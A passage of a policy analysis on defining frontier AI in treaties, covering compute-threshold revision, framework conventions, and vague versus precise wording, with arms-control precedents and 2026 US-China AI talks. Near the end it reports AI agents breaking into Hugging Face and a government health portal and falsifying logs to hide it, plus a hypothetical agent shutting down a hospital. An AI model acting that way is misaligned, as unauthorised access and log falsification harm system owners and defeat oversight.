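Suppose the Director-General learns of a new training method and lowers the ban from 10²⁴ operations to 2 × 10²³. A Chinese company that planned a run of 5 × 10²³ operations has to stop. If China then withholds its approval, the old limit returns on the 31st day and the company can apply to start again. The procedure gives the governments a month to negotiate, which may be enough for an emergency but not for a lasting disagreement. The drafters could reverse the default, so that an emergency change stayed in force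 until both governments agreed to lift it. Either government could then keep the lower limit in place, but neither would find such a treaty easy to sign.

### The cost of a slow review

Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations because a dangerous capability takes that much compute when the treaty is signed. Methods then improve threefold a year, towards the low end of published estimates. The parties review the threshold every three years, and each change takes another year to come into force. A year is realistic, given that the Novichok additions took 20 months and several Wassenaar changes took 15 to 18 months to enter American law.

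The first new threshold applies four years after signature. By then the capability takes

10²⁶ / 3⁴ = 10²⁶ / 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Just before the change, the threshold is therefore 81 times too high. If reviewers base the new threshold on what they know in the third year, it is already three times too high when it comes into force in the fourth, and it is 81 times too high again by the time it is replaced. More frequent reviews reduce the error considerably, as the table shows.

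| Review every | Delay before a change applies | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 81-fold |
| 3 years | 2 months | 32-fold |
| 1 year | 1 year | 9-fold |
| 1 year | 2 months | 3.6-fold |

Reviewers could also allow for expected progress when they set each threshold. In the three-year scheme, a new threshold takes effect one year after the evidence it is based on and stays in force for three years. If reviewers chose the level expected to be right at the midpoint of that period, two and a half years after the evidence, the threshold would be about five times too low at the start and five times too high at the end. It would cover some harmless models at first, but a fivefold error is much more tolerable than an 81-fold one.

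Another option is a threshold that falls by a factor of three every year unless the parties vote to stop it. Even a wrong rate would be better than none. If methods improved sixfold a year, this threshold would be 16 times too high after four years, while a fixed threshold would be 1,296 times too high.

All this assumes a treaty aimed at a fixed danger. If the parties wanted to cover only the leading models, and the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, their threshold would be 625 times too low after the same four years. The parties therefore can't write an automatic rule until they agree on whether the threshold should rise or fall.

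### Experts, vetoes and ratchets

The main argument for letting experts change the threshold is speed. A technical panel can meet monthly and read test results that ministers would not understand. Governments, however, object to being bound by changes they did not approve. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus and leave each member to write its own rules. Even the non-binding characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is "without prejudice" to what states may later agree.

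The MTOPS record suggests that experts may not be independent either. The companies that wanted to sell faster computers supplied the forecasts, and the government accepted them without a formal study. AI developers will likewise know more than any panel about their next models and methods, and they will have a stake in the result. A treaty could require the panel to publish its reasons and could cancel a change if the required evidence is missing, which American law did not do.

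Limits on what the experts may change would address part of the governments' objection. A treaty might let a panel move the threshold by up to a factor of three each year, within a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and require a formal amendment for anything else. A government would then know the worst case when it signed. The Montreal Protocol's division between adjustments and amendments is good evidence that states will accept binding changes of this kind, but it is weaker evidence for AI, because companies already had substitutes for many of the controlled substances by the time of the 1995 adjustment, whereas a lower compute threshold could hold back a state's most valuable industry.

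Some supporters of strict rules might prefer a ratchet, under which the parties can tighten the threshold but never relax it. This would protect the treaty from the kind of lobbying that kept raising the MTOPS limit. But the parties could not correct a threshold that was too strict or became so over time. If the United States had been unable to raise its limit of 195 MTOPS, exporters would have needed licences for ordinary office computers by 2004. Cautious governments would foresee this problem and insist on a looser threshold at the start.

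Some control lists allow items to be removed when they no longer matter, as well as new ones to be added. The American rule of 2023 ended controls on certain silicone fluids because countries outside the Wassenaar group could make them. It also ended controls on technical data for metalworking processes that manufacturers now used to make golf clubs and cars. An AI treaty will need similar removals if society's defences improve or testing shows that some kinds of large model are harmless.

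It is probably better to allow changes in both directions but make tightening easier. A lower threshold could take effect within two months unless the parties voted it down, while a higher one would need a positive vote and published evidence that the newly exempt models were safe. If the threshold triggered only reporting and tests, a mistaken reduction would give some companies a few months of unnecessary paperwork. If it triggered a ban, the same mistake could halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so governments would be right to demand a vote before any change.

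## Framework conventions that leave the definition to later protocols

Negotiators who can't agree on a definition of frontier AI could sign a framework convention without one and write the definition later. In a framework convention, states first agree on aims and broad duties, and they set up a secretariat and a conference of the parties that meets regularly. They leave the detailed rules to protocols, which are further treaties on particular subjects. Each party decides separately whether to join each protocol.

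A framework convention on AI might commit its parties to "take measures" against catastrophic misuse of advanced AI and to meet every year. Some years later, a protocol could require tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A government could belong to the convention and attend every meeting without accepting the protocol or its threshold.

### Ozone and climate

In March 1985, states signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the layer but didn't limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It defined "controlled substances" by listing eight chemicals: five CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to halve their use of the CFCs over about a decade. The convention came into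 force in September 1988 and the protocol on 1 January 1989.

The diplomats in Vienna had also passed a resolution calling for a conference on a CFC protocol, if possible in 1987, so they postponed the definition but set a target date for it. They were also lucky, because two months after the signing British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

Progress was much slower after the UN climate convention of 1992. The convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but negotiators left "dangerous" undefined. In 1995 the parties set a 1997 deadline for agreeing a protocol, and they met it at Kyoto, but the Kyoto Protocol came into force only in 2005. It set no emission limits for China or other developing countries, and the United States, which had ratified the convention within months, never ratified the protocol.

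The Kyoto Protocol didn't define "dangerous" either. It listed six gases and limited each industrialised country's emissions to a percentage of their base-year level. The Paris Agreement of 2015 came closest to a definition with its aim of keeping warming well below 2°C. As Kyoto did, a protocol can regulate something countable while "dangerous" stays vague in the convention. The parties to an AI convention could likewise require reports on large training runs without first agreeing on which models are dangerous.

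### The CCW's other protocols

The CCW, where states discuss autonomous weapons, is a framework convention. A state that joins must accept at least two of its protocols, so every member has some specific duties. Three protocols came with the convention in 1980, and the parties added one on blinding lasers in 1995.

In December 2002 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to negotiate another protocol, on explosive remnants of war (unexploded shells and bombs left behind after fighting), and they adopted it 11 months later. It requires states to clear up these remnants but doesn't ban any weapon, which probably explains much of why they agreed so quickly.

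But a mandate to negotiate doesn't guarantee a protocol. The CCW's parties spent about four years negotiating one on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. They gave up in 2011, when about 50 states objected that the draft was too weak. Many of those states already belonged to a stricter treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

### Fast and slow protocols

The Montreal Protocol was unusually quick for an environmental protocol. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of framework conventions for AI, Villalobos and Maas (2024) note that the two protocols to the biodiversity convention came into force ten and twenty-one years after it. The table compares the conditions in four cases with those for frontier AI. The entries are judgements, and some are contestable.

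| | Ozone | Climate | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 1987, in force 1989 | 1997, in force 2005 | 1995, in force 1998 | None by late 2026 | None |
| Evidence of harm | Strong but incomplete | Strong on the cause, weaker on the pace | Plain | Disputed | Some incidents; size of the danger disputed |
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Nearly every industry | Very few | Many arms makers | A handful of companies |
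| Substitutes | Within reach | Expensive in the 1990s | Other military lasers stayed legal | None that the main military powers accept | None for the most capable models |

Chemists had warned about CFCs since 1974, but when diplomats met in Montreal to negotiate the ozone protocol, researchers were still collecting the measurements that tied CFCs to the Antarctic ozone loss. The negotiators nevertheless agreed enough to name the substances to be controlled. Governments have no comparable agreement on which AI models could cause a catastrophe.

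Industry's position probably mattered as much. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the change, but a company forbidden to train a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. This is a serious difficulty for a protocol that caps training, but a much smaller one for a protocol on reporting or testing, which lets the company keep its product.

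The small number of producers is the most encouraging sign for an AI agreement. The Montreal Protocol also required its parties to ban imports of the listed substances from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Access to advanced chips could give countries a similar reason to join, as Belfield proposed, but only while a few countries control the supply.

Voting rules only partly explain which protocols are adopted. The parties to the climate convention never agreed on a voting rule for such decisions and adopted Kyoto by consensus, as the CCW's parties did with their protocols on lasers and explosive remnants. The consensus requirement blocked rules on autonomous weapons because a few powerful states were determined to object. Majority voting has been more useful after adoption, when the Montreal Protocol's parties wanted to tighten limits they had already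 accepted.

### Proposals for an AI framework convention

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the only AI treaty governments can realistically agree on. Without one, they expect rival regimes. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead, while China might bring developing countries into a treaty on sharing the benefits of AI. A convention could contain vague commitments on both subjects and leave the details to protocols. Every party could also take part in the later negotiations, unlike a country left out of a smaller agreement.

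Their other main argument is uncertainty. Early in a technology's development, regulators can still change its course but often don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Treaties are so difficult to amend that a detailed one written in a hurry could fix a poor definition for decades. Because compute thresholds go out of date quickly, this is a good reason to keep the threshold out of the main text, but a weaker reason to have no threshold anywhere.

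Scholefield and colleagues outline nine possible protocols in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The protocols are grouped under sharing benefits, addressing risks, and making legitimate decisions about advanced AI. Under the protocol on safety and security, only a joint international laboratory could develop models whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level. The paper describes that level in words, so the definition would still need work even with the protocol in place.

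Villalobos and Maas acknowledge several objections to their own proposal. Governments may treat a vague minimum as sufficient. They may also ratify the convention but refuse its protocols, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol. A treaty could give the false impression that somebody is regulating AI, and so crowd out better ideas. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that resorting to a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

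Delay is a particular problem for AI because the technology changes during negotiations. Even in the ozone case, the most successful example, just under four years passed between the signing of the convention and the protocol's entry into force. If training methods improved threefold a year, a compute threshold chosen at the signing would be more than 60 times too high by then.

Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid in which states would write specific duties, including bans, into the convention wherever they already agree, and postpone only the rest. The convention would list the protocols the parties must negotiate, perhaps with time limits, and an international body would check compliance from the start. If states won't accept full verification, the convention could create a basic system that the conference of the parties could develop without a new protocol. They also suggest making access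 to markets or to AI benefits depend on compliance.

This would remove several of the usual weaknesses, but it depends on enough initial agreement. One of the proposed immediate bans covers "highly advanced" AI that can plan over long periods. Nobody could apply that wording without a definition, so the first treaty would have to include one instead of leaving it to later protocols.

Chatham House doubts that any binding agreement is possible for now and expects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing would be worse for governments than cooperating. That is also a possible argument for starting early. When the ozone hole over Antarctica was reported in 1985, diplomats already had a convention and a plan for a protocol.

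### The Council of Europe's convention

One AI framework convention already exists, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, after negotiations that lasted about two years according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Its principles include transparency, oversight and non-discrimination, but it defines AI broadly and has no separate category for frontier models.

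An early draft of the Council of Europe's convention allowed for further binding instruments on particular sectors because of the convention's "framework character". A protocol on frontier AI could in principle be one of them, but the convention doesn't oblige its parties to negotiate any protocol. Its exemptions for defence, national security and most research before release would also make it hard for governments to use the convention to cover a military model or impose duties before training begins. The European Commission (2025) says that national security activities must still respect applicable human rights law.

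The convention also leaves a gap in how it covers companies, because each party chooses its own approach, which it must then declare. As of late October 2026, the Council of Europe convention's status table shows three such declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), the lead author of GPPi's study, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. Private companies build most frontier models, so the gap matters more for frontier AI than for uses such as a government's software for assessing benefit claims.

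The same table lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention was therefore not in force. According to LexBlog, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if four states, three of them members, had ratified on 10 December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027, because it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

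Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments show that they support regulation. Signing has some legal effect, since a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies. Ratification would go further and start the work of the conference of the parties, which could monitor how governments apply the convention, and some governments may be wary of that monitoring.

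Another limit is that a state outside the original group can join only with the unanimous consent of the parties, as Villalobos and Maas point out. They compare the AI convention with the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which India has declined to join partly because it had no role in the negotiations. China hasn't signed the AI convention and might well react in the same way.

### Whether deferral gets states started

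Postponing the definition seems to help governments sign. The United States and the EU both signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened for signature, although their approaches to regulating AI differ widely. China has had similar success with the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Russian business site Klerk reports that 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and that the number later reached 38. The organization's work includes exchanging technology and coordinating national strategies, which a government can support without deciding which models are dangerous.

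Signing is easy, though. The slow ratification of the Council of Europe's convention suggests that vague duties don't guarantee prompt commitment, even if two years isn't unusually long. The Vienna Convention took three and a half years to come into force. Neither AI agreement has yet shown that states will go on to accept limits on frontier models.

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are a harder test of this approach. The CCW's parties already had a framework convention, a regular forum and the power to add protocols when they first discussed these weapons in 2014. More than twelve years later they had no protocol on them. No rule obliged them to finish, and a state that preferred the existing law lost nothing when another year passed without agreement. In November 2026 the parties gave the group of experts two more years, again by consensus.

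### Deadlines, votes and interim duties

A deadline works best when it specifies what states must produce. The Vienna resolution and the climate parties' decision of 1995 both called for a protocol by a particular year, and states delivered one each time. The LAWS experts also met their 2026 deadline, but they produced only elements of an instrument because their mandate called for nothing more. An AI convention should therefore specify the protocol it requires, such as one defining the models that need testing before release. Even then, a deadline can produce a text on time without making the important states join, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol.

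Majority voting on protocols would stop one government from blocking a text, but the United States or China could still stay out. Drafters can delay a protocol's start until the states that matter have joined. Montreal needed 11 ratifications from parties with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the listed substances. Such a condition also gives large states bargaining power. Once the United States had rejected Kyoto, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004. The United States would probably have similar power over an AI protocol if the condition were based on chips.

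Interim duties address stalling more directly. A convention could require its parties to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations and every serious incident until a protocol defines frontier AI. A government that disliked the threshold could not escape it by prolonging the talks, so it would have a reason to propose something better. A variant based on the CCW's two-protocol minimum would require every party to accept a basic reporting protocol when it joins.

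A government content with light reporting could still block anything stricter. The convention could raise the interim duties after a missed deadline, for example by adding an outside test after three years. But a state that expects to miss the deadline would treat the test as part of the original bargain and might refuse to sign.

An interim threshold is also a definition, so negotiators would still have to argue about what counts as frontier AI. But a temporary number attached to a duty to report should be easier to agree on than a permanent one attached to a ban.

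## Vague wording or precise triggers

A convention could leave the definition of frontier AI to a later protocol and, until then, require reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Diplomats have used both precise numbers and deliberately undefined terms for at least a century, and arms control treaties give some idea of what each can achieve.

### Precision, vagueness and ambiguity

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements by their obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how firmly a rule legally binds the parties, precision is how clearly it specifies what they must do, and delegation is how much authority they give to courts or other outsiders to interpret and apply it. Each can be high or low regardless of the others. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, were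 binding and precise but gave outsiders very little authority.

A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. In an example from the paper, drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour slow to 40 when told to "drive slowly", but a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Similarly, a ban on training above 10²⁸ operations could restrain companies less than a vague promise of caution, if they meant to keep the promise.

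Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, is set by a legislature that decides in advance what is unacceptable, while a standard, such as "do not drive recklessly", leaves that decision to a court afterwards. Standards work within countries because judges build up precedents. American antitrust law, for example, prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade" and relies on the courts to decide which deals count. Abbott and colleagues call this mixture of vague wording and strong delegation a common and effective response to uncertainty. Between states there is seldom a judge, so governments usually interpret for themselves the standards that are supposed to restrain them.

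A vague term such as "most advanced" has no clear boundary, while an ambiguous one, such as "today's" in the Bletchley Declaration, has two or more definite meanings. CIE's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* describes negotiators who deliberately choose ambiguous wording that both sides can accept without giving up their contradictory positions. A famous case is UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the English text has no "the" before "territories", Israel could read this as some of the territories and Arab states as all of them. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, and the two sides have disagreed about the phrase ever since.

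### The case for each

Vague wording lets rival governments sign the same agreement. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe the advantages of precise, binding law but find that governments and companies often prefer softer agreements. A loose text takes less time to negotiate, and each government can describe it at home in its own terms. If no one knows which models will be dangerous in five years, a government also risks less by accepting a phrase it can reinterpret than by accepting a number. A phrase can also cover inventions that its drafters did not foresee.

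Precise triggers make an agreement easier to apply once it is signed. Parties can check one another only if they agree on what to look for, and a government finds it harder to excuse its own conduct when the text contains a number. Companies also learn in advance what the law will require of them. Precision can even appeal to governments that dislike international authority. According to Abbott and colleagues, the United States asked for precise definitions of each crime at the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court because it wanted to limit the court's discretion. A government that distrusts a future AI agency might want exact thresholds for the same reason.

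The Camp David accords of 1978 between Egypt and Israel show both approaches. Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* reported that each signatory could proclaim agreement while interpreting the words differently, and that letters attached to the text spelled out some of the differences. The two governments later signed a treaty with a map and a timetable for the Sinai peninsula, and Israel finished withdrawing in April 1982. The accords also promised "full autonomy" for the West Bank and Gaza without settling what it meant, and the talks about it ended without agreement.

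Egypt and Israel could write a precise text about Sinai because they had already settled the substance, which they had not done for the West Bank, so the map alone does not explain the success in Sinai. Even with the map, they disagreed over some boundary markers at Taba, a small beach resort. The treaty provided for arbitration, and in 1988 a tribunal decided mainly for Egypt.

Critics think ambiguity is harmful as well as unhelpful. A review in the Middle East Quarterly, *Ambiguity, Coping and Governance* (2000), relays the complaint that the ambiguity of the 1993 Oslo accords let leaders win public support for the deal and then let the parties go back on it. The blog post *Against clarity again with some Stebbing*, which otherwise favours diplomatic ambiguity, accepts that a stronger or better-informed party can exploit it. In AI, the better-informed party would usually be the government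 whose companies build the leading models.

### Cruisers, test explosions and cluster bombs

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers agreed to build no warship above 10,000 tons except capital ships (roughly, battleships) and aircraft carriers. In practice this limited cruisers. The treaty defined a ton as 2,240 pounds and specified that ships be weighed fully manned and equipped for war, but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel avoided penalising navies that had to cross oceans.

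The definition itself worked well, but navies soon treated the limit as a target and built a series of cruisers just under it, and the treaty didn't restrict how many they could have. Some navies also cheated. Italy's Zara class was more than a tenth over the limit, and Japan built overweight cruisers too. The wording made this cheating easy to recognise, although there were no inspections. British staff were able to work out the weight of one Italian cruiser when it came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. By then the treaty was about to expire, because Japan had renounced it two years earlier in a political dispute over the relative size of the fleets.

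The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 on underground nuclear weapon tests led to an argument about measurement. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves they produced, using a relationship of roughly this form:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and a depends on the local rock. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the correct value of a was about 0.35 higher there. An analyst who used the Nevada value would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and would take a lawful 150-kiloton test for one of about 440 kilotons.

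In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. That year each country let scientists from the other measure an explosion at its test site, and a 1990 protocol allowed such measurements for larger tests. The treaty came into force in December 1990. Because the limit was a number, scientists could check whether tests stayed within it, but they could do so convincingly only after relations had improved enough for them to visit. Outsiders who estimate training compute have a similar problem with utilisation.

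The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms and can find a single target, destroy itself and deactivate itself. The exemption covers certain artillery shells, such as a German one that releases two submunitions, but not an American bomb that scatters 40 small warheads. By the end of 2023, the parties had destroyed all their declared stocks. The numerical limits settled which weapons members could keep but had little influence on which states joined. The United States, Russia and China never did, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022.

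### "Nuclear explosion", "nuclear weapon" and "peaceful purposes"

Wording that is precise enough for some cases can be too vague for others. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining an explosion. The partial ban of 1963 used almost the same words, also without defining them, yet Abbott and colleagues class it as quite precise. It applied to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake. The 1996 treaty also covers underground experiments that may release no more energy than a few kilograms of TNT.

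During negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the nuclear powers disagreed about how small an explosion to allow. They eventually abandoned the idea of a permitted size, and the United States has since interpreted the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2019 American officials said that Russia was probably not observing this standard, and Russia denied it. Writing "zero" into the treaty would have removed one possible excuse but wouldn't have settled the accusation, because the monitoring network is designed to detect explosions of about a kiloton and can easily miss one a thousand times smaller. The treaty isn't in force, mainly because several states, including the United States, haven't ratified it. Still, only North Korea announced any nuclear explosions between 1999 and 2025, so the ban seems to have worked reasonably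 well as a political norm.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 doesn't define "nuclear weapon", as delegations to the talks on autonomous weapons pointed out. That gap has caused little trouble, partly because inspectors account for nuclear material and rarely have to decide whether an object is a bomb. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that might be enough to make one. The treaty also specifies exactly which states may keep nuclear weapons, namely those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967.

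Other words in the same treaty have caused more difficulty. A state that designs detonators may claim it has not begun to "manufacture" a weapon, and this has been one of the arguments over Iran. Article VI asks the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, which Abbott and colleagues cite as an example of wording that leaves states broad discretion. States without nuclear weapons have complained about the results for more than fifty years. A firm deadline would have given them something to enforce, but the nuclear powers would almost certainly have refused to accept one.

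In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states agreed to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". American lawyers took "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive". Soviet lawyers had taken it to mean "non-military" and objected to American spy satellites, but they stopped objecting once the Soviet Union had its own. Both governments then had an interest in the looser meaning, and they later used their satellites to help check compliance with other arms control treaties.

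The treaty's more exact ban on placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" was also interpreted leniently. In 1967 the Soviet Union was testing a missile that would carry its warhead through part of an orbit. The United States decided that a partial orbit did not count as "in orbit", so it did not treat the tests as a violation.

In all six cases, politics had more influence than wording on whether the important states accepted a limit and kept to it. Wording mostly affected what they argued about afterwards and whether anyone could settle the argument. Six well-known treaties are a small sample, and governments that expect to comply may be the most willing to accept exact terms.

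### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China announced the results of their September 2026 summit in nearly identical sentences, but with different terms for the technology. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version, presented alongside it in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" in both places. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

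The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that in May the two governments had similarly endorsed the same phrase about strategic stability but meant different things by it. They also set up a trade board for "non-sensitive goods", a term that appears to exclude AI and advanced chips.

The loose wording did let the talks begin. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent head the talks, with a first session held in September and another due by the end of November. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the two countries planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Officials can do this without agreeing on what to call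 the models.

An incident channel needs more than that, but InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what information the governments would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The table applies their suggestions to two real incidents from 2026 and an invented one.

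| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, an American company | Yes | Probably not |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health data portal | No, unless it also entered systems in the US or China | Probably not |
| An AI agent accidentally shuts down a hospital in Shanghai | Yes, if it had no permission to be there | Yes |

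Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government might not know it had anything to disclose.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the pledge. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

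"Involved" could describe an officer who approves each strike or a general who switched the system on last week. A state could honestly adopt the weaker meaning. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the GGE that the references to control in its text on autonomous weapons don't require constant direct human control. The Shenzhen pledge may still be a useful signal, and it could lead to something written. But if one side later accused the other of breaking the pledge, neither would have a text to cite.

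President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and, as the Associated Press reported, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies are fierce competitors and might not have signed if it had created legal duties. The external audits may be its most useful part, but an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Financial auditors, for example, have detailed rules about what counts as revenue. Unless the companies accept comparable rules for AI, an auditor can do little more than check whether each company follows its own policy, and a company with a weak policy would pass easily.

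### When each choice works

Vague words do little harm in a voluntary text, because a government can ignore any interpretation by another government that it dislikes. Such a text can also contain numbers, as the Wassenaar export control lists do, because each state still decides what to put into its own law. But governments are somewhat wary of voluntary texts. Abbott and colleagues note that soft commitments can weaken a state's objections to harder ones later.

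The most important question for a binding agreement is who decides what an unclear word means. If the parties let a court or an agency decide, the terms can be vague. The EU does this by letting the European Commission designate models that pose systemic risk. American and Chinese negotiators are unlikely to give anyone such authority over their companies. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Without an outside authority, each government would interpret a vague duty in its own favour, so a binding agreement between the two would need precise terms.

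A precise threshold is useful only to the extent that the parties can measure compliance. At present, a compute threshold agreed between the United States and China would share some of the weakness of the zero-yield standard, because neither government could reliably tell whether a training run was just above or just below it. Drafters could allow for this uncertainty. When the United States and the Soviet Union set the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI agreement might likewise treat an excess of up to 30 per cent as a matter for discussion rather than a violation.

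The choice also depends on the number of parties. Two governments can settle doubtful cases privately, as American and Soviet officials did from the 1970s in a joint commission on their treaties limiting nuclear arsenals and missile defences. They can also change a numerical threshold quickly. To keep amendments quick, Scher and colleagues limit how many parties must approve changes to their draft treaty. A hundred governments will interpret a vague phrase in many ways, and private talks can't reconcile them all. A large agreement therefore needs a secretariat, a court or exact terms more than a small one does. But a hundred states also find it harder to agree on exact terms, which is why so many large agreements are vague.

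The effect of a vague word also depends on where it appears in the text. In the scope clause, it may do little damage if the duties depend on something else, as with "nuclear weapon". In a trigger, it lets each party decide whether its own duty has begun, which is the present problem with the incident channel. In an obligation, it makes a breach very hard to prove, as it has for half a century in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

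### Vague scope with precise triggers

These cases suggest a combination. A treaty could describe the systems it covers in broad words and attach each duty to a fact that the parties can check. The general purpose criterion for chemicals and the layered definitions in some AI proposals have roughly this structure. An invented AI clause might read:

> This agreement covers advanced AI systems that could contribute to a catastrophe. A party shall notify the others at least 30 days before any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and within 72 hours of learning that a covered system has entered a computer network without the owner's permission.

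The governments would not have to agree on which existing models are "advanced" before signing. If training compute stopped being a good guide, they could replace the figure without changing the scope clause. A company could find out from the second sentence what it had to report to its government.

One objection is that this only moves the dispute. Governments that disagree about which models are dangerous will also disagree in the talks on the number, and later about how to count. The clause about networks is also open to dispute. An AI agent might find a password on a public website and use it to log in, and its developer could claim that the owner's carelessness amounted to permission. The word "covered" also makes the trigger depend on the vague scope, so a government could deny that the agent was an advanced system.

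The objection is partly right, but moving the dispute can still be worthwhile if the new question is smaller and evidence can help answer it. Two governments may be unable to agree on whether a model is capable of contributing to a catastrophe, but they can usually agree on whether an agent logged in to a particular hospital's network on a given day, and server logs can help them find out. In the 1980s, seismologists largely resolved a dispute that diplomats had turned into a question of measurement. Moving the dispute achieves much less when the other side can't observe the trigger, as with very small nuclear explosions.

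Drafters can also remove some of the remaining vagueness by deleting "covered" from the second duty and applying the duty to any AI agent that acts without a person approving each step. A government can then no longer avoid the duty by arguing about what "advanced" means. The change would mean more notifications, including some about trivial break-ins, so the parties would probably want to set a minimum level of harm for notification.

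A scope clause has no effect by itself. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall within the clause's broad wording but trigger no duty until something went wrong. In time, companies and officials might treat the 10²⁶ threshold as the real definition. To prevent this, the treaty could attach one light duty to the scope clause, such as answering within a month another party's written questions about any covered system. A government could reply that its model wasn't covered, but it would have to do so openly, and the other parties could judge that claim for themselves.

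For the United States and China, an incident trigger currently looks more practical than a compute trigger. China can't easily count the operations in an American data centre, but the owner of a Chinese network may notice a break-in without help from Washington. Similarly, the parties to the 1963 test ban could monitor it largely from outside. Identifying the intruder would be harder, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their actions. A government that found an unknown AI agent in its hospitals would need to ask the other side whether it recognised the agent, and could use the new channel to do so even before the two governments agree on a name for the technology.
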